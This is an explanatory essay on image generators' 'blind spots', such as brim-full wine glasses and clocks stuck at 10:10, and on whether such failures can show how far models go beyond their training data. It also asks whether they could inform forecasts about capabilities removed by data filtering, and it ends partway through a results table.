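# Can the things AI models fail to generate show how far they go beyond their training data?

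## What a generation blind spot is and why a forecaster might use one

A generation blind spot is something that an AI model reliably fails to generate even though the concepts involved are common in its training data, the material it learned from. Most known cases come from image generators, programs that turn a written request (a prompt) into a picture. For years these programs failed to draw a wine glass full to the brim, a clock showing a time other than 10:10, or a person writing with the left hand, and some still fail. Wine glasses, clocks and writing hands are common online, but pictures of them in these arrangements are rare.

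Such failures may matter to people who forecast AI risks. Developers want to know whether a model can develop a dangerous ability that its training data didn't contain. Testing whether a model can draw a full wine glass looks like an easy and harmless way to measure how far it can go beyond what it learned from.

### The wine glass and the missing shade of blue

The wine glass example became famous in early 2025, when Alex O'Connor, who makes philosophy videos, devoted one to it. According to the summary in Video Highlight's *Why Can’t ChatGPT Draw a Full Glass of Wine?*, O'Connor repeatedly asked ChatGPT for a glass of red wine filled to the brim and kept getting glasses that were about half full. Rewording the request or asking for an orange liquid did not help. Yet the same kind of system has little trouble with stranger requests, such as a horse in a swimming pool. O'Connor's explanation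 was that the training data probably contains few photographs of brim-full wine glasses.

The video connects this to an old puzzle about where ideas come from. David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), argued that imagination only rearranges what experience has supplied, by "compounding, transposing, augmenting, or diminishing" it. Someone who pictures a golden mountain, for example, combines gold with a mountain. Hume then raised a possible exception, a person who has seen every colour except one shade of blue. If all the other blues are laid out from darkest to lightest, the person will notice a gap. Hume thought most people would agree that he could fill it from imagination alone, which means that at least one simple idea can arise without the matching experience. Hume kept the general rule anyway, calling the case "so singular, that it is scarcely worth our observing".

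O'Connor tried the puzzle on ChatGPT, which made a row of blues, deleted one and recreated it exactly by blending the two neighbours. This is a weak test of Hume's question because ChatGPT had produced the deleted shade a moment earlier. The comparison with the wine is more useful, because blending two neighbouring blues gives the blue between them, while blending photographs of an empty glass and a full one gives a double exposure rather than a half-full glass. O'Connor suggested that people may have an innate ability to abstract a quantity, such as the volume of wine, from the scenes where they saw it, and that ChatGPT struggled to do the same.

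### How a text-to-image model works

A text-to-image model learns from pictures paired with captions. LAION-5B, one of the largest open collections, holds more than five billion such pairs from the web. Most of the generators that researchers have tested for blind spots are diffusion models. To train one, a program adds random noise to a picture and has the model predict the noise, so that subtracting the prediction would restore the picture. The model also receives the caption, which a text encoder has converted into numbers. After each prediction, the program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the error a little smaller.

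To make a picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the prompt at every step. *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems* (Chen, Chakka and Ghadiyaram, 2025) used 30 steps per picture with the older model Stable Diffusion 1.5, while the newer generator used in the main experiments of *Wizmos* (Zhao, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) needs four. Many systems do this on a compressed version of the picture and expand it at the end. A different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, so a single bad picture proves little. Some recent generators build pictures in other ways, but they also learn from pictures paired with text.

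A prompt leaves most of the picture open. "A glass of juice" does not specify how full the glass is, so the model chooses for the user, as Zhao and colleagues point out. A configuration is a particular state or arrangement of a thing, such as the fill level of a glass or the position of a clock's hands. A model's default is the configuration it produces when the prompt names none. Cazzaniga (2026) notes in *It's Always 10:10* that the usual default for clocks is 10:10, a pose that watch advertisers have favoured for decades and that the generators presumably picked up from their training photographs. For human hands, the default may be the right hand. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes an automated search for biases that selected several hypotheses of this kind for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Image.

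Captions help explain why defaults are so strong. Chen and colleagues use the example of kitchen shelves. Most photographs show them full, and captions usually list what is in a picture, not what is missing. A model is therefore trained on few pictures of empty shelves and few captions that describe a shelf as empty. The same is probably true of wine. People who caption a photograph of a normally poured glass have no reason to write that it is 40 percent full, so the model gets little practice connecting words to fill levels.

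A model has a blind spot when the prompt names a configuration other than the default and the model still gets it wrong, often by drawing the default instead. A default alone is not a blind spot, since drawing 10:10 is a reasonable choice when the prompt names no time. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in food, where a prompt for an exact fraction of a pizza tends to produce a whole pizza or a conventional slice.

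Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several generators on 7,600 synthetic picture-caption pairs of empty things. A hobbyist, dogud, fine-tuned the generator FLUX to draw full wine glasses "as a fun concept", using a small number of poor photographs (*full-wine-glass*). Rapidata's *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion to Generate Full Wine Glasses* (2025) compares an unmodified Stable Diffusion with two fine-tuned versions, one of which learned from GPT-4o's feedback on its pictures.

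### Interpolation, extrapolation and composition

Going "beyond the data" can mean several things, and the fill level of a wine glass can illustrate the differences. Let 0 be an empty glass and 1 a glass full to the brim. Suppose the wine glasses in the training data are filled to levels from 0 to 0.6, with none between 0.4 and 0.5.

Drawing a wine glass at a fill level of 0.45 is then interpolation, because the value is new but lies between values seen in training. Hume's missing blue is another example. A fill level of 1 lies outside the training range, so drawing it is extrapolation. Hume's "augmenting" comes close to extrapolation, as when he derives the idea of God by enlarging human goodness and wisdom without limit.

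If the data also includes mugs and water glasses, many of them full, then fullness and wine glasses have both occurred in training, but never in the same picture. Drawing a full wine glass then requires composition, which means combining concepts that were seen only separately. Hume's example is the golden mountain.

So a full wine glass is extrapolation if we count only the wine glasses in the training data, but composition if we count every vessel. Composition seems the better description of real training data, since full mugs and full glasses of water are common in photographs. The model still has to do more than cut and paste, because it has to render fullness in a different shape. The bowl of a typical wine glass narrows towards the top, so the surface of the wine shrinks as it nears the rim, which doesn't happen in a straight-sided tumbler.

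At least one generator can transfer changes in fullness from one kind of thing to another. Zhao and colleagues built a control, attached to a word in the prompt, that changes how full a container is. They fitted it on liquids, and it also varied the amount of LEGO in a jar. But they had to fit the control with reference pictures, so the result doesn't show whether the words "full to the brim" would have the same effect on their own.

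Another possibility is that the request requires neither extrapolation nor composition, because the billions of training pictures quite likely include some wine glasses filled to the brim. The model would then only have to produce a rare configuration from its training data, despite its tendency to produce a very common one.

Concept distance and coverage help to compare blind spots of different sizes. Concept distance is the number of attributes in which a request differs from the nearest kind of example in the training data. If the data include half-full wine glasses and brim-full tumblers but no brim-full wine glasses, a request for a brim-full wine glass is at distance one, because it differs from the nearest examples only in fill level or only in vessel. If the nearest example is a half-full wine glass in someone's right hand, a request for a brim-full one in the left hand is at distance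 two. Coverage is the share of possible values or combinations that appear in the training data. Four kinds of vessel and four fill levels make 16 combinations, so data that lack only the brim-full wine glass have a coverage of 15 in 16, or about 94 percent.

### The forecasting argument

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause large-scale harm, such as giving substantial help in making a biological weapon. One way to keep it out of a model is data filtering, which means removing selected material from the training data before training starts. Filtering works only if the model can't reconstruct the missing material from what remains. This is hard to test directly, because fully checking a weapon recipe would mean following it. A harmless substitute task, called a proxy, would be much easier to work with, and blind spots might serve as one.

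1. Measurement premise: blind spots show how far a model gets beyond its data.
2. Transfer premise: what holds for blind spots also holds for dangerous capabilities.
3. Stability premise: today's failures will last long enough to support a forecast.
4. Conclusion: as long as the blind spots persist, models are unlikely to produce dangerous capabilities that were absent from their training data.

*The Infinite Index* (2022), which treats image generators as a kind of search engine, contains an early form of the measurement premise. It describes them as merging concepts learned from large datasets and as "thus limited to those concepts". The premise holds only if a failed picture reflects something the model cannot do, rather than an elicitation failure, in which the model has the ability but the request does not bring it out.

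The transfer premise is that the same limit applies to drawing a glass and to helping with a weapon, or at least that the two limits move together. The tasks differ widely. An image model finishes a picture of a glass in one go, and anyone can see whether it is right. Help with a weapon would come as text or as a long series of actions, probably from a different model, and would depend on many steps that all have to work.

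The stability premise is that a failure is evidence about next year's models as well as this year's. A forecaster needs this premise because a forecast made today concerns models that do not exist yet.

No published study appears to make the whole argument, from measured blind spots to a dated forecast of a dangerous capability. Its parts are in separate literatures: experiments on how models generalise, tests of image generators, and studies of models trained on filtered data.

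Forecasters can use the argument in two directions. Suppose a forecaster watched O'Connor's video in early 2025. In it, a generator trained on an enormous number of pictures could not put more wine in a glass, which is about as small a step beyond the data as one can think of. A working weapon design would be many steps beyond the data if its crucial parts had been filtered out. The failure reassures the forecaster, who now expects the dangerous capability to arrive later.

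Then, in March 2025, OpenAI released a new image generator for ChatGPT, and Windows Central reported that it could finally draw a full wine glass. A forecaster who accepts the same premises would treat this as a warning. A limit that looked solid is gone, so the limit expected to hold back the dangerous capability may be weakening too, and the forecaster would expect that capability sooner. This inference does not need the stability premise, but it does assume that the new model can go further beyond its training data than earlier models could, and that OpenAI did not just add pictures of full wine glasses to that data.

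The computer scientist David Reid draws both inferences in *In vino veritas est intelligentiae artificialis?*, an April 2025 comment from Liverpool Hope University, though he is concerned with intelligence rather than danger. He reads the half-filled glass as a symptom of older systems' broader limitations, and the full one as a shift towards "something resembling actual reasoning".

### What "never saw directly" can mean

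People who make this argument tend to talk about things a model "never saw directly" in training. The phrase has at least three meanings, and a forecast can go wrong if the forecaster switches between them.

The training data may not state, show or imply a fact at all, as with an unpublished laboratory measurement. A model could get such a fact only by guessing or by having someone run the experiment.

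The training data may instead contain all the facts but never combine them. For example, one paper might describe a method and another a material on which it would work, while no document mentions both. The full wine glass is such a case if the data contain full tumblers and half-full wine glasses but no full wine glasses. Filtering is weakest here because each document may look harmless to whoever decides what to remove.

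The material may also be present in the training data but rare. A few wine glasses filled to the brim may appear among many ordinary ones, or a hazardous document may slip past the filter and remain as one page among billions. It is then false that the model was never trained on the material. If it fails to generate the material, it has failed to draw on something in its data, which is weak evidence of what it could do if the material were gone.

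The three cases can look identical because each produces the same half-full glass. Telling them apart requires examining the training data, which the companies behind the best-known image generators do not publish.

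## Theory and experiments in which the training data are known

Because the training data of commercial models are secret, researchers can instead study models whose training data are public, or write a program that draws thousands of simple pictures and train a small model only on those. Such a small model differs greatly from ChatGPT, but the experimenter knows exactly which configurations its training data contain.

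A model's failure to generate something can show how far the model goes beyond its training data only if researchers can measure how far the request was from that data. They have measured this distance using geometry, frequency and counts of attributes, and a request that is close to the data on one scale can be far from it on another.

### Geometry and frequency

A program stores a picture as a list of numbers, so the picture can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. On a line, the hull is everything from the lowest point to the highest, so a fill level of 0.45 lies inside the hull of levels from 0 to 0.6, and a level of 1 lies outside it. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) count a new picture as interpolation if it lies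 inside the hull of the training pictures and as extrapolation if it lies outside.

Nearly everything is extrapolation by this definition. The argument rests on a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds 2^(d/2)/d. That threshold is about 51 points for 20 dimensions and about 11 trillion for 100. Even a 64-by-64-pixel colour image has 12,288 dimensions.

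The same is true of real pictures. Balestriero and colleagues ran three standard picture collections through a trained recognition network, which turns each picture into 512 numbers, and kept only some of those numbers. When they kept ten, 90 to 95 percent of the test pictures lay inside the hull of the training pictures. When they kept thirty, 14 percent of the handwritten digits and at most 1 percent of the photographs did. Recognition networks still do well on test pictures outside the hull, so the researchers concluded that hull membership is a poor guide to what a model can handle. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted in an appendix that, under this definition, generalising in high dimensions requires extrapolation.

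The convex hull of the raw training images, which is the set of all their weighted averages, is not useful for studying blind spots. A weighted average of photographs looks like a double exposure, so almost any sharp new photograph lies outside the hull, whether it shows a half-full glass or a full one.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the problem is the choice of space. If a bent wire has a training point at each end, the hull is the straight line between those ends. The points along the wire are outside the hull, but they are still between the training points when measured along the wire. To straighten the wire, Bonnasse-Gahot used an autoencoder, a network that compresses data through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs them. Four to eight numbers could replace the 128 in a recognition network's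 last hidden layer without losing accuracy, and in that smaller space most test pictures lay inside the hull. Even there, closeness to the training pictures predicted accuracy better than hull membership did.

Whether a request counts as interpolation therefore depends on how one describes it. A person can describe the wine in a glass with one number, its fill level, but a generator may not represent it that way internally.

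In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts occur in five public collections of captioned pictures. They counted a concept as present in a picture if the caption named it and an automatic tagger also found it there. They then compared the counts with the performance of 34 models: 10 versions of CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a text, and 24 image generators.

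Each tenfold increase in the number of training pictures of a concept raised performance by the same amount. If going from 100 pictures to 1,000 adds five points of accuracy, going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds another five. The pattern held after Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the test pictures, and it also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic pictures. More than two-thirds of the concepts had an almost negligible frequency in the training data. On a test of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake, CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower than on a standard test, though the gap was smaller for larger models.

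This law can explain why a generator fails to draw an ocarina, one of the rare things in that test, but not why it fails to draw a full wine glass. Wine and glasses are both common, and the count for image generators covered only nouns, so it left out "full". The pairing of "full" with a wine glass is rare. *RADIANCE* (2026) calls this "compositional rarity" and describes how an object's usual form can suppress an unusual attribute, so that a request for a dolphin with thorns may yield an ordinary dolphin.

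A measure of how rare a pairing is has to account for how common its parts are. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) does this for 21,718 words in the captions of LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million picture-caption pairs. Its measure, pointwise mutual information, compares how often two words share a caption with how often they would do so by chance. If "wine" and "full" each appeared in 1 percent of captions, they would appear together by chance in one caption in 10,000. If they appeared together much less often than that, the pairing would be rare even for words that common.

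A model can handle a pairing that is rare in its training data. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested CLIP on combinations of objects that never occurred together in its training data. They could accurately predict its performance from the frequencies of the individual objects, and concluded that CLIP learns objects separately and can recombine them. However, CLIP only matches pictures with text. Two objects in one scene can also each keep their usual look, whereas a generator that draws a full wine glass has to change how the glass itself looks.

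### Concept graphs and the multiplicative rule

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues introduced the idea of concept distance in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023). They describe each kind of picture by its attributes and arrange the kinds in a concept graph, where each kind is a point and a line joins any two that differ in only one attribute.

Their main experiment used circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small, which makes eight kinds of picture. The 5,000 training pictures covered four kinds: large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. Three of the remaining kinds, such as large blue triangles, were one attribute away from the nearest training example, and small blue triangles were two away. The model received each request as a three-digit code, so a misunderstood sentence could not explain a failure.

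The model learned to draw the missing kinds in order of distance. By the fourth pass through the training data, it drew roughly the right shapes and sizes. Until about the tenth pass it strongly favoured red, the majority colour in training, much as deployed generators default to 10:10 when drawing clocks. It learned to draw the distance-one kinds in blue around the twentieth pass, and the small blue triangle only around the fortieth. The order also held when a fourth attribute, background colour, was added.

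The model started producing the small blue triangle late and suddenly, although it had been getting better at shape, colour and size for some time. Okawa and colleagues explain this with a multiplicative rule. A picture is right only if every attribute is right, so the chance of success is the product of the chances for each attribute. If the chance is 0.5 for each of the three attributes, the chance of a correct picture is 0.125. If it rises to 0.9 for each, a 1.8-fold improvement, the chance of a correct picture rises almost sixfold, to 0.729.

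They also give a simple formula for how this develops over time. Suppose a model has probability p of picking up any one skill at each step of training, independently of the others, and never loses a skill. After t steps, the probability that it has all n skills is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

With p = 0.1, after seven steps the model has a 52 percent chance of having any given skill but only a 0.15 percent chance of having all ten. A forecaster who watched only the complete task would almost never see the model succeed. But a single skill takes 22 steps to reach a probability of 90 percent, three skills together take 32, and ten take 44, only twice as long as one. If dangerous capabilities depend on many parts in this way, a model's long failure at the whole task is little evidence of how close it is to having the parts, and it would be better to test the parts separately.

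What the model could draw depended on which features appeared together in the training data, as well as on distance. In another experiment, Okawa and colleagues chose four kinds of training image so that the only small objects were triangles. When they asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles, even though a small red circle differs from the large red circles in the training data only in size. With no other small shapes in the training data, the model had no basis for separating smallness from triangles. Fine-tuning on missing kinds of image did not fix this, and in some cases it overwrote what the model had learned before. A model could similarly fail to draw a full wine glass if nearly every wine glass in its training data is partly full.

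The authors call concept distance "only" a null model, a starting assumption to compare results against, because it counts every attribute as equally important. In their test on photographs of faces, the model mostly learned combinations of gender, smile and hair colour in order of distance, but it learned one unseen combination before it had mastered those in its training data. The authors explain this by the gender imbalance in the photographs.

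They also varied the number of pictures of one kind in the training data, from none to 300. About ten pictures of large blue circles were enough for the model to learn to change colour. Learning to change shape took more pictures of large red triangles, and below a threshold the skill did not develop. The authors suggest that data filtering may therefore work even if it misses a few examples. But because the threshold differs between skills, a developer relying on this would have to know the threshold for the hazardous skill in advance. It may be low, since the model learned to change colour from only about ten pictures out of thousands.

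### The Visual Generative Lab

Attributes with only two values can't show whether a model extrapolates. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, therefore built the Visual Generative Lab, a set of experiments in which small diffusion models learn to draw simple shapes from exact numbers. Separate models learn the size, position and number of circles, and the angle of arrows. After training, the researchers request values between those in the training data and values outside the training range, and a program measures the results.

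All the models in the standard design were 100 percent accurate on values from their training data. The table gives results for new values, averaged over ten training runs for rotation and three for each of the other skills. The last column shows how a model would score outside the range if it always drew the nearest training value.

| Skill | Training range | Values tested outside the range | Accuracy between training values | Accuracy outside the range | Nearest training value |
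|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Radius of 5 to 20 pixels | 1 to 4 and 21 to 30 pixels | 96.8% | 51.5% | 7.1% |
| Position | Up to 18 pixels from the centre, horizontally and vertically | 320 positions at least 4 pixels outside | 97.4% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Rotation | 45° to 315° | 316° to 359° and 0° to 44° | 100% | 68.0% | 11.2% |
| Count | 2 to 7 circles | 0, 1, 8 and 9 circles | No values to test | 52.5% | 0% |

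The models interpolated almost perfectly and extrapolated a little, which is more than copying would achieve. For size, every model succeeded up to a radius of 24 pixels and failed at 27 and above, where the circles began to look square. Changing the range of training radii changed this limit. A model trained on radii from 9 to 16 pixels succeeded up to 18, and one trained on 11 to 26 succeeded up to at least 32. For position, accuracy fell from 49 percent at 4.6 pixels outside the training square to 11 percent at 5.8 pixels, and the models tended to place distant circles too close to the square.

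These limits differ from one skill to another, even when measured on a common scale. Sethi and colleagues divided each distance by the width of the training range. At distances up to one-sixth of that width beyond the range, accuracy was 100 percent for size, 68.0 percent for rotation and 29.7 percent for position. Even in models this simple, a failure in one skill would be a poor guide to how far another skill extends beyond the training data.

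For rotation, too, whether the task counts as extrapolation depends on how the angles are described. The authors count angles from 316° through 0° to 44° as extrapolation. But angles form a circle, so these angles also lie between two training values, 315° and 45°, and one could call the task interpolation across a wide gap. The model receives each angle as its sine and cosine, the coordinates of a point on a circle. In those coordinates, the missing angles lie outside the convex hull of the training angles.

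The average of 68.0 percent for rotation is also misleading. The authors trained ten models with the same design, data and schedule, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. Within the training range, the ten were practically indistinguishable. Outside it, four drew almost every angle correctly, with an average error below 2°. Three had average errors of 8° to 15°, and the other three had average errors of 43° to 59°. The authors illustrate one of these last three, which drew X-shaped blobs instead of arrows at angles close to 0°.

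The training data and the design therefore determine, at best, a range of distances that a model can go beyond its data, and each training run is one draw from that range. Three failures in ten runs are too few to estimate the range precisely, and the paper puts the true failure rate anywhere between 11 and 60 percent. A forecaster who sees a blind spot in one released generator also has only one draw, and a second run of the same training might not produce it. Tests inside the training range would not have revealed the difference between the ten models. Across the designs tested, accuracy between training values was only weakly related to accuracy outside the training range for size and position.

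Models trained on 80,000 pictures instead of 10,000, for about the same number of steps, extrapolated no better once random variation is taken into account. Models with 306 million weights instead of 22 million did better on average at count (72.1 percent) and position (42.5 percent), but worse at size (44.5 percent) and rotation (62.0 percent). One of the three large rotation models collapsed near 0°, as the small ones had.

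Other design choices made more difference, though none helped with everything:

- **How the number enters the model.** The standard design uses a simple linear layer. With a common alternative based on sine waves, accuracy outside the range fell from 51.5 to 7.1 percent for size and from 68.0 to 26.6 percent for rotation.
- **How the number influences the drawing.** Using it to adjust the network's internal activity, instead of adding it to the input, raised position from 29.7 to 61.5 percent but lowered size from 51.5 to 31.0 percent.
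- **Architecture.** A U-Net, an older type of network, reached 79.6 percent at count. At rotation it scored 11.2 percent, no better than drawing the nearest training angle.
- **Compression.** Models that worked on compressed pictures, as many commercial generators do, scored 7.1 percent for size and 0 percent for position. With the same compression, a version that divided each compressed picture into 64 pieces instead of 16 reached 36.1 percent for size.

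Replacing the numeric inputs with text made the models more like real generators but much less accurate on values that were not in the training data. A sentence stated the requested value, and CLIP's text encoder converted it for the model. Accuracy on the training values stayed at 100 percent, but accuracy between them fell from 96.8 to 13.3 percent for size and from 100 to 60.9 percent for rotation. For sizes outside the training range, accuracy fell to zero. There was only one run for each skill, and the size model had only 16 different sentences to learn from, so these results are weak evidence about generators that learn from billions of captions. But they show that the form of a request can determine whether a model interpolates.

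The simple formula for the multiplicative rule assumes that skills are independent, which can be checked in models that learned several skills at once. In a model trained on size, position, shape and colour, requesting a size outside the training range left accuracy for the other three skills at 100 percent. Requesting a position outside the range reduced accuracy for shape from 100 to 32.0 percent and for size to 79.5 percent, although the requested shapes and sizes were familiar. Colour was unaffected. Multiplying separately measured success rates would therefore overestimate success for some requests.

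### Variety and volume

Drawing a full wine glass looks more like a problem of composition than of extrapolation. In experiments on composition, the most important factor is coverage, meaning how many of the possible combinations appear in the training data. Sethi and colleagues trained models on four shapes in eight colours, which make 32 combinations, and kept the total number of pictures at about 15,000. Models trained on eight combinations drew 38.4 percent of the missing ones correctly. This rose to 89.6 percent with 16 combinations and 100 percent with 24. Showing more pictures of the same combinations brought no consistent gain.

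High coverage did not always work. Models trained on at least three-quarters of the combinations of shape and count got the shape right in only 10.0 percent of the combinations left out, mostly because neighbouring objects touched and merged.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, reached a similar conclusion with models that recognise images instead of generating them. They first found that most possible adjective-noun pairs never occur in LAION-400M, and that even plausible ones such as "tiny seat" or "melted apple" are rare or absent. More data of the same kind would not cover every combination, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than any dataset.

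Uselis and colleagues then trained networks to name two attributes of a picture, such as the colour and the identity of a digit. When each attribute had three possible values and each value appeared in two combinations, the training data covered six of the nine possible combinations. The networks were nearly perfect on those six, but for coloured digits, accuracy at naming the digit dropped by around 78 percent on the other three. In a harder setting, where each value appeared in only one combination, they quadrupled the number of pictures without adding combinations, and accuracy on the missing combinations still dropped by 60 to 80 percent. Adding either combinations or values improved accuracy.

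The networks also changed internally as coverage grew. Below about 10 percent coverage, they relied on accidental features and did no better than chance on new combinations. Between 25 and 75 percent, they contained the information about each attribute, and their accuracy on new combinations reached 60 to 80 percent. Above 75 percent, accuracy exceeded 90 percent on most datasets, and the networks had developed what the authors call a linearly factored representation.

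A network represents a picture internally as a vector, a list of numbers that can be added and subtracted. In a linearly factored representation, the vector for a combination is the sum of one vector for each attribute value. The vector for a red square is then "red" plus "square". If wine glasses worked this way, a model could get the missing combination by arithmetic:

full wine glass = half-full wine glass − half-full tumbler + full tumbler.

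The half-full parts cancel, as do the tumblers, and what remains is "full" plus "wine glass".

Uselis and colleagues prove that under such a representation, two combinations per value are enough for a simple classifier to recognise every unseen combination. With ten colours and ten shapes, a classifier trained on 20 combinations could recognise the other 80. The theorem also requires the vectors for different values to be sufficiently independent, which is impossible when there are too many values for the number of dimensions in the space.

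If large models met these conditions, sparse data would be no obstacle, and a filter that removed only certain combinations would remove very little. But in the experiments, networks trained from scratch developed the required linear structure only after training on most of the combinations, and web data contain few of them. Large pretrained models seem to have part of this structure. When the theorem's method was applied to CLIP and to the DINO models, which learn from pictures without captions, the best model exceeded 90 percent on at least one attribute in every dataset, but none came close to perfection on all of them. It is therefore hard to predict from coverage alone which missing combinations a large model will manage.

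### Training objectives and captions

The way a model learns matters too. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) compares diffusion models with MaskGIT, which represents a picture as tiles from a fixed catalogue and learns to predict the catalogue number of each missing tile. Catalogue numbers have no order, so predicting a nearly identical tile counts as an error like any other. A diffusion model predicts continuous quantities, so a small error counts less than a large one.

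The authors used the same cube of shapes, colours and sizes as Okawa and colleagues. The diffusion model learned to draw combinations at distance one and distance two, while MaskGIT did much worse, especially at distance two. To find out why, they changed one part of the design at a time. Neither how pictures were compressed nor the use of missing tiles made a decisive difference. Replacing the catalogue numbers with continuous values produced the big improvement. Adding a second, continuous training goal to MaskGIT gave it part of the missing ability.

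They also found that composition typically failed when they withheld each attribute from the model 10 percent of the time during training, even though every later request stated all the attributes. This fits the suspicion that captions without fill levels contribute to the wine glass problem. If so, a generator could train on many pictures of full vessels and still learn fullness badly.

A model that fails to generate a combination in such experiments may still have learned parts that can be used to make it. In *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion models trained on coloured digits and on faces. They gave the models an example of an unseen combination and assembled new pictures of it from patterns the models had already learned.

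### From small models to large ones

Almost all of these results come from small models and simple pictures, and the researchers are cautious about generalising from them. Okawa and colleagues compare their models to laboratory animals. They say their results suggest what to look for in large generators but can't be applied to them directly, just as doctors can't directly apply a mechanism found in mice to people. *Imbalance in Balance* (2025), which studies how to balance concepts in training data, criticises synthetic studies of composition as often too small and too reliant on fixed categories to match the task of generating images from text.

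Sethi and colleagues say it is still unclear how far their findings apply to natural images. As a first step, they asked eight released image generators for red circles and arrows on a white background. None followed the requested size better than chance. When asked for a larger circle, they enlarged it by at most 8 percent of the requested increase. The best generator, FLUX.2 klein, scored 58.0 percent on count, 89.4 percent on position and 74.4 percent on rotation. Sethi and colleagues warn against comparing these figures with those of their own models, because the ranges, tolerances and training data differ. Circles of every size are surely common in the generators' training data, so the failure on size is probably not a failure to extrapolate.

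Uselis and colleagues deliberately made their task easy by using single objects and two attributes, and by selecting the best version of each network by its results on the test itself. They expect more attributes to make the task harder. But large models may have advantages that compensate, and pretrained models did outperform the small networks in every comparison.

To move towards realistic data, Farid and colleagues trained models on driving videos, leaving out two combinations of time of day and turning direction. The continuous model produced the missing combinations more than twice as often as the discrete one, though both had modest success rates. In a card game that required a language model to combine two separately learned rules, a version that reasoned in continuous vectors solved 12.33 percent of the problems, compared with 4.87 percent for one that reasoned in words. Farid and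 colleagues call the language result preliminary.

They also name a limitation that more computing power would not remove. In models trained on web data, the relevant attributes are unknown or entangled with one another. A small blue triangle is at distance two because the experimenters chose three attributes and decided which combinations to leave out. To measure the distance for a full wine glass, someone would first have to decide whether the shape of the bowl, the colour of the wine and the camera angle count as attributes, and each decision could change the distance.

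## What deployed image generators fail to draw

Outsiders can rarely tell how far a request is from a commercial image generator's training data, but they can count how often the generator gets the request wrong. Mistakes are easiest to identify in images of clocks, because the angles of the two hands show whether the time is right. People may disagree about whether a glass is full to the brim or just very full.

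### Clocks that stay at 10:10

The most thorough measurement of a blind spot so far is Cazzaniga's October 2026 test of 52 models on Magnific, a commercial platform that offers generators from many companies. Every picture had to show three identical clocks in a row, set to 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. These times are far from 10:10 and from one another. The clocks were wristwatches, wall clocks or old-fashioned alarm clocks, and the order of the times changed from round to round.

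The description of the scene stayed the same while the request for the time took four forms:

- **No time.** The prompt left the hands to the model.
- **Digits.** The prompt listed the three times.
- **Words.** The prompt described each hand's position. For 2:35, the hour hand had to point "seven twelfths of the way from the 2 to the 3" and the minute hand exactly at the 7.
- **Words and a reference dial.** The prompt repeated the description and came with a plain drawing of three dials whose hands were already in the right places.

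All 52 models received the prompt without a time. The 20 current models, the latest generation of each company's line, also received the other three forms of request, except that two of them don't accept a reference picture. Each current model made nine pictures for each form, and Cazzaniga kept them all instead of picking the best.

Two AI models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, then read the clocks. They were not told which generator had made a picture, which times the prompt had named or what the study was about. They reported where the hands pointed, and fixed rules counted a clock as right if the minute hand was within five minutes of the target and the hour hand within 0.6 hours. The two models' reports led to the same verdict for 96.0 percent of the dials in the main study. A third AI model voted on the rest, and Cazzaniga decided the few cases that remained.

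When the prompt didn't specify a time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67 percent of the pictures from the 52 models. The table gives the results for the 20 current models.

| Request | Pictures | All three clocks right | All three clocks at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time | 180 | No target | 69% |
| Digits | 180 | 34% | 21% |
| Words | 180 | 30% | 18% |
| Words and a reference dial | 162 | 75% | 2% |

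Naming the time in digits moved many clocks away from 10:10, but two-thirds of the pictures still had at least one wrong clock. Describing the hands in words did slightly worse, though the difference could be chance. Among models that could use a reference dial, it raised the share of fully correct pictures by 37 percentage points over digits (95 percent confidence interval 28 to 45). The pattern held when Cazzaniga halved the permitted errors, although the shares fell to 19 percent for digits, 17 percent for words and 69 percent for the reference dial.

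Cazzaniga also ran 12 of the current models on a second platform, Higgsfield. They got 54 percent of the pictures fully right with digits, 50 percent with words and 81 percent with the reference dial, compared with their 52, 45 and 80 percent on Magnific. The results are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one platform or one set of pictures, though the second run added no new models and took place on the same day as the first.

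### Differences between models

Almost none of the models scored near the average of 34 percent. With digits, three of the 20 got all nine pictures right, and eleven got none right. Together, the 20 models drew 43 percent of individual dials correctly with digits. If each dial had an independent 43 percent chance of being right, all three would be right in only about 8 percent of pictures. The actual figure is much higher because a few models drew most of the correct dials.

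The next table shows eight of the 20 models.

| Model | Dials at 10:10 with no time requested (of 27) | Fully correct with digits (of 9) | Fully correct with words (of 9) | Fully correct with a reference dial (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Flare | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 22 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Seedream 5 Lite | 18 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
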